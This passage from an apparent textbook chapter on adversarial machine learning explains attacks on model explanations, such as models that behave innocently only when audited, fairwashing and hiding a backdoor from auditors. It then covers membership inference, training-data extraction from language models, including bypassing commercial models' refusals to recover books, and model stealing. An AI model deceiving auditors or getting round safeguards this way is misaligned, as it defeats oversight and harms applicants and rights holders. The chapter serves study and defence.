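Vadillo and colleagues add that explanations make some new deceptions possible. A doctor who might otherwise overrule a wrong diagnosis may accept it if it comes with a convincing explanation. An attacker could also wait for a case that the doctor has already misdiagnosed and make the model give the same wrong diagnosis.

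### Measuring a changed explanation

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that are still among the top k after an attack. Rank correlation compares the whole ranking. The usual version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of features and d is the number of places each one has moved. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

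Suppose the lender's model uses ten features, and the ones that counted most towards a refusal were postcode, income, debt and job tenure, in that order. After an attack, the order is income, debt, job tenure and postcode, with the other six unchanged. Two of the original top three features are still in the top three, so the overlap is two thirds. Postcode has moved three places and three other features have moved one place each, so Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6 × 12 / 990 = 0.93. By both measures, the explanation has changed only moderately. But the lender's letters list only three reasons, so they no longer mention postcode, the one that mattered to an auditor looking for discrimination.

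Another attack might replace income and debt with job tenure and loan size but leave postcode at the top. The overlap would fall to one third, but the auditor would still see postcode in the explanation. For her, the test of a successful attack should be whether postcode has dropped out of the top three.

For surrogates, the usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the model.

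None of these measures captures whether anybody believed the false explanation. Baniecki and Biecek describe a user study in which 140 people gave 3,500 judgements on whether a model had correctly classified film reviews as positive or negative. Manipulated explanations deceived many of the participants.

### Small changes to the input

The first attack on explanations came from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. If I(x) is the list of scores for an image x, and D measures the difference between two such lists, their attacker's aim is to

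maximise D(I(x), I(x′)) over all x′ within distance ε of x, while the predicted class stays the same.

In an evasion attack, the change in the prediction is the goal. Here an unchanged prediction is a side condition. The attack works as follows:

1. Choose what D should reward. One version lowers the scores of the k most important pixels, another moves the centre of the heat map as far as possible, and a third raises the scores in a region of the attacker's choice.
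2. Increase D by projected gradient descent, the same method of small steps that evasion attacks use.
3. After 300 steps, keep the image with the largest D that the model still classifies as before.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on 512 ImageNet photographs and three attribution methods. In one example, the model correctly recognised a trailer truck before and after the attack, but the highlighted area of the heat map moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to manipulate. They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by naming the training examples that affected it most. In a test on photographs of roses and sunflowers, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five after the attack.

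Random noise alone could produce part of the measured change. At the same size as the attacks (ε = 8), it reduced the overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after the perturbation to less than 30%, although it did not change the overall shape of the heat maps much. The designed attacks reduced the overlap much further.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new heat map in full. If T is the heat map the attacker wants, the attack looks for the image x′ that minimises

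‖I(x′) − T‖² + γ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖².

The first term brings the explanation closer to T, the second keeps the model's output f the same, and γ sets the balance between them. In one example, T was an image of the words "this explanation was manipulated". The team tested each of six explanation methods on 100 photographs. T was usually the explanation of a different photograph, so a picture of a dog could receive the explanation of a picture of a cat. The classification never changed, and the model's outputs typically changed by about a thousandth.

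### Why small changes are enough

Many neural networks consist of linear pieces joined at sharp edges. Within a piece the gradient is constant, and at an edge it jumps. Suppose a model's score for an applicant is the larger of two numbers:

3 × income + job tenure, and income + 3 × job tenure.

An applicant with an income of 0.50 and a job tenure of 0.49 scores 1.99. The first formula gives the larger value, so the gradient assigns income three times the weight of job tenure. If income falls to 0.49 and job tenure rises to 0.50, the score is still 1.99, but the second formula now gives the larger value, so job tenure has three times the weight of income.

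Dombrowski and colleagues state the general reason in terms of geometry. All the inputs that receive the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. The attacker moves the input along this surface, which leaves the output unchanged. Wherever the surface bends sharply, the perpendicular swings round. The change in a (normalised) gradient is at most

the surface's largest curvature × the distance moved along it.

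This attack cannot work on a linear model, because the model's gradient is the same for every input. Ghorbani and colleagues add that, as with evasion, the possible change in the explanation grows with the number of features, so an attacker can change the explanation far more for a photograph than for a loan application with ten features.

If sharp bends cause the problem, smoothing them should help. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the model's predictions unchanged but computed the explanations from a smoothed copy of the network. This recovered the original heat maps, and explanations remained much harder to manipulate when the attacker targeted the smoothed copy directly. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, object that the explanation describes a different network from the one that makes the decisions. They prefer to average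 several explanation methods, since a change that distorts one method's explanation often doesn't distort another's.

Recent attacks need less access to the model and work on more kinds of input. *eXIAA* (Pesce and Wei, 2025) changes the explanations of image classifiers in a single step, using only their predictions and explanations. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) makes inaudible changes to sound recordings that distort a fake-audio detector's explanations without changing its labels.

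All these attackers can change an input but not the model. An outsider might use such an attack to mislead a doctor about where to take a biopsy. The lender could do much more because it can also change the model.

### Models that are innocent only when questioned

Slack and colleagues consider a firm that wants to deploy a biased model and must first satisfy customers and regulators who will examine it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods question the model about artificial applicants, and these are often easy to recognise. If LIME adds noise to a real application, the result may be a person with 2.7 children and minus three years in her job. The firm exploits this in four steps:

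1. Take real records and create artificial ones from them, in the same way as LIME or SHAP would.
2. Train a second classifier to tell the real records from the artificial ones.
3. Build an innocent model that uses only a harmless feature.
4. Deploy a combination that passes inputs that look real to the biased model and all others to the innocent one.

The experiments used COMPAS, German Credit, and a dataset on crime in 1,994 US communities. The biased models' decisions depended only on race or, for German Credit, only on gender. LIME and SHAP normally identified this feature as the most important. The table gives the results when the innocent model used a single feature.

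| Data | Method | Race or gender no longer the top reason | Deployed model agrees with the biased one |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 100% | 100% |
| | SHAP | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 100% | 100% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | LIME | 91% | 100% |
| | SHAP | 85% | 80% |

The last column matters because an attack that hides bias by making the model less biased has not deceived anyone. In the SHAP attack on the crime data, the deployed model gave a different answer from the biased one for a quarter of the communities. This can happen only when the deployed model misclassifies a real community as artificial, so at least a quarter of them received the innocent model's answer. The LIME attacks did not have this drawback.

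SHAP was also harder to fool when the innocent model used two features. SHAP's scores must add up to a fixed total, so it tends to spread them over several features. With two features, race was no longer the top-ranked feature in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on the crime data. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so the attacker has to know which method will be used.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains why the owner has so much freedom. Real data usually fill only a thin surface within the space of possible inputs. A model's predictions for real people fix its behaviour along that surface, but the owner can choose how the model responds to movement away from the surface.

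For example, suppose each postcode has exactly one branch of the lender, so that a postcode's risk score p always equals its branch's risk score q. A model that computes 2 × income − 3p gives every real applicant the same score as one that computes 2 × income − 3q. But the gradient with respect to p is −3 in the first model and 0 in the second, so a gradient-based explanation would show the postcode's risk lowering the score only in the first. The formula 2 × income + 3p − 6q also gives the same scores, but its gradient with respect to p is +3, so a risky postcode would appear to be an advantage.

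Most defences therefore try to keep the artificial inputs realistic. Baniecki and Biecek list several that sample from the neighbourhood of real records or discard unusual ones. One of these also detects the attack by checking whether the model behaves abnormally on altered records compared with real ones. A newer attack gets past this check. Kumar and Kasyap (2026) report in *Crushing the Evidence* that it can hide a model's reliance on a backdoor trigger even from an auditor with full access to the model's parameters.

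An auditor could often find the bias without any explanations. The biased COMPAS model labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, so its statistical parity difference (the gap between groups' rates of a given decision) was 1, the maximum. Anyone with its real decisions and the defendants' race could have seen this. However, a model's owner can choose which decisions to show the auditor. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) cites work on samples picked to look fair while staying close to the true distribution of cases.

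### Fairwashing with a substitute model

Instead of disguising its model, the lender could give the auditor a simpler and fairer one and claim that it describes how the real one works. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, coined that word for giving the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Their program, LaundryML, produces rule lists, which are short chains of if-then rules that people can read. In their main scenario, a group of people complains about unfair decisions and the company has to explain them. The company labels each complainant with the real model's decision and searches for rule lists that minimise

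(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Unfairness here is the statistical parity difference. Raising β makes the rules fairer but less faithful. The program produces many rule lists, and the company picks the most convenient one.

The team ran 12 searches per dataset, each for 50 rule lists. They kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the real model and chose the one with the highest fidelity. Adult Income is a set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. ProPublica Recidivism contains the same kind of records as COMPAS.

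| Data | Real model's gap | Substitute's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| ProPublica Recidivism | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

An auditing program that ranks features by importance placed gender second in the real Adult model and last in the substitute. The ProPublica result is less convincing because the substitute's decision differs from the model's for one person in four. An auditor who compared their decisions might well reject the substitute.

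It was easier to deceive people one at a time, because an explanation of a single decision has to match only that decision. In the Adult experiment, the model had turned down 2,634 women whose neighbourhood in the data showed a clear gap between men and women. For each of them, LaundryML found a rule list that gave the same decision but had no gap between men and women with similar records.

A substitute model can have high fidelity and still hide a gap in approval rates from an auditor. Suppose the lender's model approves 400 of the 800 applicants in group A (50%) and 60 of the 200 in group B (30%). The lender shows the auditor a substitute that makes the same decisions except that it approves 40 more people in group B. The substitute approves half of each group, so it doesn't show the 20-point gap, but its overall fidelity is still 96%. All the disagreements are in group B, where fidelity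 is only 80%.

The auditor should therefore ask for fidelity in each group. A substitute's approval rate in a group can differ from the model's by at most the share of that group on which the two disagree. If fidelity is at least 95% in both groups, the substitute can understate the gap between their approval rates by at most 10 percentage points.

In 2019 the team found that a substitute fitted the complainants slightly better than other people, which might have helped an auditor to spot it. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) later found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such substitutes also work for people outside the original group and for other models, and concluded that detection would be difficult.

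### Reasons that are true but selected

A lender may be able to manipulate an explanation without saying anything false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan. The bank could tell the applicant either that he would have received the loan if he had belonged to a different demographic group, or that he would have received it if his income had been twice as high. Both statements may be true of the same model, and the bank prefers the second.

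*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) considers a provider that secretly keeps sex, relationship and marital status out of its counterfactuals but tells an auditor that it always reports the smallest change that would reverse the decision. The auditor can check whether the explanations fit the stated rule. But if both rules give the same results for every case in the audit, the auditor can't tell which one the provider used, even with full access to the stated procedure.

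The usual measures, such as checking whether each explanation accurately describes the model, will not detect this kind of attack.

### When the owner is the attacker

In most of these cases the attacker owns the system, and the victim is an auditor, a regulator or a refused applicant. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) attributes the motive to pressure from regulation and public image. Both push companies towards fairness and transparency, but a company only has to appear fair and transparent to satisfy either.

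Defences against outsiders do not help when the lender is the attacker. The lender would have to be the one to smooth an explanation, average several methods or train a model to have stable attributions. Rieger and Hansen explicitly assume that the attacker cannot change the network, but a lender can change the network, the explanation method, the background data and the letter.

A single applicant can do little about this. In experiments described by Baniecki and Biecek, a user who tried to expose a provider's false explanations by requesting more explanations needed an impractically large number of queries. An auditor can do more, depending on what the lender has to disclose. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies this for predictions rather than explanations. It considers an owner who wants a particular answer about a particular person from its model without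 losing accuracy. The researchers edited a trained model's parameters on four datasets and could reverse the decision about any one person they chose, with a single exception, while keeping the model's error score within 1% of the original.

They argue that an auditor who could only query the edited model would not notice the edit, but one with the training data and code would. Instead of editing a model, the owner can train many ordinary models and keep the one that gives the convenient answer. To catch that, the auditor also needs a search plan that the owner registered in advance.

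The same reasoning applies to explanations. Someone inspecting the lender's code would see a component that recognises artificial applicants, but would not see that the lender had chosen the most convenient of several explanation methods, unless the lender had committed to one beforehand.

The owner can also give an auditor false answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a check based on "canaries", which are cases whose true outcome the auditor knows from another source. In the example above, the lender could hide its 20-point gap by reporting 40 of its 140 refusals in group B as approvals. If the auditor has refusal letters from ten of those 140 people, and the lender doesn't know which ten, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of the ten is among the altered 40.

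*ExpProof* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that a company uses the same model for everyone and has computed each explanation correctly, without revealing the model. This would stop the lender from editing its letters. It would not help if the lender had trained the model to produce innocent-looking explanations, because correctly computed explanations could then still mislead people.

Better explanation methods may not be enough to prevent fairwashing. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), it remains possible as long as an auditor relies on explanations computed after the fact instead of inspecting the model.

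### Can an attack corrupt an explanation that was never faithful?

Some researchers doubt that such explanations are reliable even without an attack. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that ordinary training rewards a model only for its predictions, so the features in an explanation may not be the ones that drive the prediction. Even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary, since another equally accurate model might have yielded a different one. If explanations are already unfaithful, there seems to be nothing for an attacker to corrupt.

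An explanation method that is unreliable in general can still be right in a particular case. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, the original model used only race, and for one defendant LIME correctly gave race a weight of −0.42 and every other feature a weight of zero. After the attack, LIME gave race a weight of zero and an irrelevant feature a weight of 0.42, although the attacked model made the same decisions as the original. A regulator who relied on LIME would have rejected the original model and might have approved the attacked one.

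Ghorbani and colleagues point out that in their own attack, the gradient correctly describes the model both before and after the input is changed, as it does for the two nearly identical applicants in the example with two formulas. The reader is misled by assuming that similar inputs have similar explanations. LIME's explanation of a disguised model is also accurate for artificial applicants, but the reader wrongly assumes that the model treats real ones the same way. In both cases the attacker corrupts the conclusion a person draws, which requires only that the person trust the method.

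The objection applies more strongly to the measurements. If an explanation changes almost as much under random noise as under attack, a large change mainly shows that the explanation method is unstable.

### Reasons that a language model gives

If the lender's assistant tells an applicant that a smaller loan would suit her because of her income, she will take this as the reason for the advice, so it counts as an explanation here. But the model generates the reason as text, just as it generates the advice, without measuring what influenced its output. A tester can measure the influence of one factor, such as the applicant's gender, by changing it in the question and seeing whether the advice changes.

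*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compares the factors stated by five language models with the measured influences. The two matched in some cases, but in others the model left out a factor that mattered, sometimes a demographic one, or exaggerated one that did not. Such an omission is an attack only if somebody causes it on purpose, for example if a lender instructs its assistant never to mention postcodes.

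The paper also considers an auditor who can check only a few factors. If she picks them all from the model's own list, any factor left off the list escapes checking. She can remove the advantage of leaving a factor off by using a small share of her checks on factors chosen without regard to the list. An auditor of the lender's refusal letters could likewise test the effect of postcode every time, whether or not the letters mention it.

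## Attacks on privacy and on the secrecy of the model

An attack on privacy or secrecy succeeds when the attacker learns something that the system's owner, or the people in its data, wanted to keep from him. The attack need not change the model. Someone who wants to know whether a neighbour once applied to a lender can find out by sending the lender's model ordinary-looking queries. These don't reduce the model's performance, so the lender can't detect the attack that way. It might notice an odd pattern of queries, but to find out how much its model leaks, it has to attack its own model.

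### Secrets about people and secrets of the owner

| Secret | What the attacker learns | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Whether a known record was in the training data | A neighbour applied for a loan |
| Attribute | A missing detail of a partly known record | The neighbour's income |
| Record or text | Part or all of a training example | An applicant's letter, word for word |
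| Property of the dataset | A fact about the training data as a whole | The share of applicants from group B |
| Parameters or behaviour | θ, or a copy that gives the same answers | How the lender decides whom to approve |
| System prompt | The owner's standing instructions | What the assistant must not discuss |

Membership, attributes and records are secrets about people, while the other three secrets belong to the model's owner. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of leakage. It calls attribute inference and data extraction stronger attacks because they recover part or all of a training example. Poisoned training data and detailed explanations can make some of these leaks worse.

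Vassilev and colleagues classify both personal data and a model's confidential parameters under privacy because researchers in adversarial machine learning have come to use the word for both. The grouping makes sense for an attacker, who can infer either kind of secret by querying the model and studying its outputs, and who can use the parameters to mount stronger attacks on the training data. It is less useful to a defender, because the attacks harm different people and a method that protects the applicants may do nothing to protect the lender's trade secrets.

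### The likelihood-ratio attack

Membership inference does the most harm when being in the dataset is itself sensitive, as in Vassilev and colleagues' example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease. The attacker usually already has the person's record, or enough of it to query the model, and wants to know only whether the model was trained on it.

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the simplest attack labels a record a member of the training set if its loss is low. This works badly because some records are easy to predict. Almost any lender's model will confidently approve an applicant with a high salary and no debts, whether or not her file was in its training data.

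Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, deal with this by estimating how models treat one particular record when they have trained on it and when they have not. Their likelihood-ratio attack has five steps:

1. Collect data similar to the target model's training data and train many "shadow models" on samples of it, half of them with the record in question and half without.
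2. Take each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). This spreads out the values near 0 and 1, so that they roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models trained with the record and another to the models trained without it.
4. Query the target model and calculate Λ = P(its answer | record in the data) / P(its answer | record not in the data), using the heights of the two curves.
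5. Guess "member" if Λ is above a chosen threshold.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, for a given rate of false alarms, no test on the same evidence identifies more members of the training set than the likelihood-ratio test. The lemma assumes that the attacker knows the true distributions of that evidence for members and non-members, but here the attacker has only estimates.

Suppose the neighbour's application was unusual because she had a low income but repaid a large loan. Shadow models trained without her file have an average converted confidence of 1, or 73%, and those trained with it average 3, or 95%. Both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. The lender's model is 93% confident, which converts to 2.6. Then Λ is about 120, so this answer is 120 times as likely if her file was in the data. For the applicant with the high salary, both curves might centre on 2.6, and an attacker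 would learn nothing from the same 93%.

The attack takes a lot of computation because the attacker must train shadow models. Carlini's team trained 256 for most of their datasets, although a small image classifier took only six minutes to train. They also tested a version that needs less computation, which performed only slightly worse. In this version, the attacker trains all the shadow models in advance, without the record, and checks whether the target model is unusually confident on the record compared with them. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes the likelihood-ratio attack as the state of the art for an attacker with enough shadow models.

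### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers used to judge these attacks mainly by balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half the records are members. Suppose an attacker faces 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, identifies 10 members with certainty, and tosses a coin for the other 1,990. On average he gets 10 + 995 = 1,005 right, an accuracy of only 50.25%, even though he has exposed ten people. An attack with a 50.25% chance of being right about each person would have the same accuracy but expose nobody.

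An attack can also have better-than-chance accuracy overall but fail to identify members reliably. Carlini and colleagues found that the simple loss attack was about 60% accurate on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranked as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was right every time. It could therefore reliably identify only images that were not in the training data, which usually does a person much less harm than revealing that their data was included.

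They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it labels as members. The table shows three of the attacks they compared on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | True-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all images | 59.4% | 0.0% |
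| Guesses confidently only about unusual images | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The likelihood-ratio attack found 27.6% of members on CIFAR-100 at the same false-positive rate, but only 1.4% on a small language model trained on encyclopedia articles.

False positives matter even more when members are rare. In a town of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are in the lender's training data, an attack with a true-positive rate of 8.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would name 84 of those 1,000 applicants and 99 other people. An attack with rates of 60% and 40%, and therefore a balanced accuracy of 60%, would name 600 of the applicants and 39,600 others. Without other evidence about a person, a name from the first attack would be wrong more than half the time, and a name from the second about 98.5% of the time.

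### Membership in a language model's training data

Few attackers can afford to train even one large language model as a shadow model, so many published attacks on language models don't use one. The success of these attacks has been hard to judge because testers have often used texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. An attack can do well on such a test by detecting differences in topic or style, without detecting membership. On several of these benchmarks, researchers have shown that a classifier with no access to the model can beat the published attacks.

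In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 of them as shadow models in each main attack. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

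The attack beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 on every model trained in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of text suited to its size. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. Training repeatedly on the same data helped the attacker. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. Text used late in training was also easier to detect than text used early.

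AUC averages over all false-positive rates, so it can mislead in the same way as accuracy. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured both in an unusually well-controlled experiment. They repeated the final 50 billion tokens of the pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers have published its training data and the order in which it was used. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chose one from each pair at random, and put it into the training data in place of some of the original text. The published model had seen the same data in the same order except for those documents, so the two models were nearly identical.

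Comparing the twin models gave an AUC of 0.767 for documents seen only once in training. But with a single threshold for all text, the attack identified only 3.8% of training documents at a 1% false-positive rate. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source, such as Wikipedia, raised this to 31.4%. No real attacker has an exact twin, but a model trained on the same data in a different order was almost as useful. Attacks without any comparison model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5, the value for random guessing.

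The experiment also shows why an attacker needs to compare a document with similar ones. Scientific papers that the team had *not* added also became more likely under the new model, because it had trained on other papers. This shift was larger than the extra effect of adding a particular paper. An attacker who saw only that a paper was more likely under the new model than under its twin could easily conclude, wrongly, that the team had added it.

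Repeating papers and combining documents both made detection much easier. When the team added each paper several times, the attack began to catch most of them at a 1% false-positive rate somewhere between four and eight copies. With 13 matched pairs of documents, a statistical test at the 5% level had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one side of the pairs. The test needed 87 pairs when the only comparison available was an earlier published version of the model. A publisher with hundreds of articles therefore has a much better chance of proving that a model trained on them than a stranger has of proving that it trained on one person's letter, though the publisher would need comparable articles that the model had never seen.

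A company that fine-tunes a public model on its own data is more exposed. If the lender did this with applicants' letters, an attacker could compare its model with the public original. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes such an attack, which runs each text once through each of the two models and trains no shadow models. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 over six datasets. Its attack found 19.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate on one dataset, and 2.6% at a 0.1% false-positive rate on another.

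### Extracting memorised text

Training-data extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data. The standard test gives a model 50 tokens of a known text and checks whether its most likely continuation matches the next 50 exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculated the probability of the exact continuation:

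p = P(first token | prompt) × P(second token | prompt and first token) × … × P(50th token | everything before it).

Even if the model gave each correct token a 90% chance, p, the probability of generating the whole passage, would be only 0.5%. The team counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, so that a user would see it at least about once in 1,000 attempts. They repeated this test every ten characters through 200 books, for 14 models with public parameters. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, and it reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book when given the book's opening words.

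Commercial models have safeguards against such copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in August and September 2025. The table shows how much of the same book they recovered from each model in one run, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Refused at first |
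|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The team had to bypass the safeguards of the two models that refused. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. They tried a total of 11 copyrighted books, including this one, and most attempts recovered no more than 10%. They notified the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing.

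A tester who has the book can check the output against it, but an attacker who wants text he has never seen must distinguish real training data from plausible invention. He can generate many candidates and use membership inference to choose among them, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues care so much about false positives. Vassilev and colleagues report that some models revealed private details such as email addresses at rates above 8%, but sometimes attributed them to the wrong person.

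A model can reproduce a text exactly without having memorised it. It can complete "Once upon a" without having memorised any particular fairy tale, and it can repeat any text that the user includes in the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare each text with similar texts that the model cannot have trained on. When they gave OLMo 2 32B the start of Wikipedia passages from its training data, it reproduced the next ten tokens about 7.5% of the time, compared with about 1.8% for similar passages that were not in its training data. So roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could have been ordinary prediction.

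Their test scores a suspected text and N comparison texts in the same way, then calculates

p-value = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

The tester claims memorisation only if the p-value is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance. With 999 comparison texts and a rate of 1%, at most nine of them may score at least as high as the suspected text. How reliably the test keeps false positives to that rate depends on how well the comparison texts match the suspected text. A text that fails the test may still have been memorised.

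When the team compared whole books in this way for Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold for 50-token passages fell to between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A passage can exceed such a low threshold, which shows that the model memorised it, and still have no realistic chance of appearing in an output. The team would therefore call a text extractable only if the model has demonstrably memorised it and will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries.

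An attacker can sometimes tell that a text was in the training data even when the text is very hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack most strongly labelled as members, of which 713 were members. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of these. So failing to extract any letters from the lender's assistant would not show that an attacker can't find out whose letters were in its training data.

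### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the result of a computation. A randomised training procedure M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

Here ε is the privacy budget, although work on evasion uses the same letter for the limit on changes to an input. A small ε means one person's record can hardly change the probability of any result. The other parameter, δ, is normally tiny and allows for a small chance of a larger leak.

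The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let D be the lender's data with the neighbour's file and D′ the same data without it, and let S be all the trained models that would make the attacker answer "member". If the lender trained on D, that answer is correct, so P(M(D) is in S) is the attacker's true-positive rate. If the lender trained on D′, the answer is wrong, and P(M(D′) is in S) is the false-positive rate. Therefore

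true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, a membership inference attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a true-positive rate of at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. An attacker could expect to find fewer than three of 1,000 members. The limit holds for every possible attack, even if the attacker knows all the other records. Adversarial training offers no such guarantee against evasion.

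The same guarantee allows a balanced accuracy of up to 73%. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit, and the two limits meet at a true-positive rate of 73% and a false-positive rate of 27%. Although ε = 1 almost rules out confident identification, someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that it offers little protection.

| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest possible true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
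|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 7 or more | Practically no limit |

The most common way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD, an algorithm that limits how far each example can shift the parameters and adds random noise to every update. The noise reduces accuracy, so developers often choose a large ε. Vassilev and colleagues mention that the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, a value at which this formula rules out almost nothing. The real leakage may be far smaller, because the formula describes the worst case.

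Testers can estimate how much a model actually leaks by attacking it, a practice called privacy auditing. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the likelihood-ratio attack's true-positive rate was 84 times its false-positive rate. A guarantee with δ = 0 would allow that ratio only if e^ε were at least 84, which means an ε of at least 4.4. The model in that experiment had no such guarantee, but if its owner had claimed ε = 1, the attack would have been strong evidence against the claim. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of privacy, because a better attack might succeed. Auditors therefore often add "canaries", artificial records that are especially easy to detect, to the training data.

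The differential privacy guarantee covers one record at a time. If the same letter appears in the data eight times and each copy counts as a separate record, the effective ε for that letter is eight times as large. A lender that trained with ε = 1 would then have a guarantee of only ε = 8 for that letter, which puts practically no limit on detecting it at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Removing duplicates before training is therefore worthwhile even with this guarantee.

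### Copying the model

An attacker who wants to steal a model can aim for accuracy on the task or agreement with the original. Suppose the lender's model and a copy each make 100 errors on the 1,000 test applicants, so both are 90% accurate. If they make the same errors, they agree on every applicant. If they make errors on different applicants, they disagree on 200 and agree on only 80%. A copy that made only 50 errors would be more accurate than the original but would disagree with it on at least 50 applicants.

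A rival lender mainly wants its copy to be accurate, and agreement with the original helps it achieve that. A fraudster who tests applications on his copy needs it to agree with the original, above all on the applications that the original wrongly approves, so a copy that corrected those mistakes would be useless to him.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on how much each answer reveals. For example, a simple lending model might use two features, income and debt, each from 0 to 1, and approve anyone whose score, 2 × income − 3 × debt, is above zero. If the lender returned the score, an attacker who knew the form of the formula could find both parameters with two applications. One with an income of 1 and no debt would score 2, the income parameter, and one with a debt of 1 and no income would score −3, the debt parameter.

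If the lender returned only "approve" or "refuse", an attacker could fix income at 0.6 and keep halving the range of debts in which the decision changes. Ten queries would show that it changes at a debt of 0.4, to within about a thousandth. Ten more at an income of 0.3 would give a second point, and the line through both points separates approvals from refusals. The attacker would have a near-perfect copy after about 20 queries but would not know the model's parameters, because a model with the score 4 × income − 6 × debt makes the same decisions.

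Vassilev and colleagues report much the same limit in general: researchers have shown that exact extraction is impossible, though an attacker may be able to build a model that behaves equivalently. Even that is computationally prohibitive in the general case. Attackers use three main methods to get close enough:

- Solving for the weights algebraically, as in the example with two scores.
- Training a copy on the original's answers, with each query chosen to be as informative as possible.
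- Measuring the hardware, such as the electromagnetic signals it gives off while the model runs.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. An attacker who knew nothing about a model with 10,000 parameters of 16 bits each would need at least 160,000 such answers to determine them all. Language models reveal far more per answer, but they also have far more parameters. Researchers have still used queries to work out the width of some commercial models' internal layers and the parameters of one layer, up to certain symmetries. An attacker who only wants similar behaviour can train another model on the original's answers, and AI companies have complained of large-scale copying of this kind.

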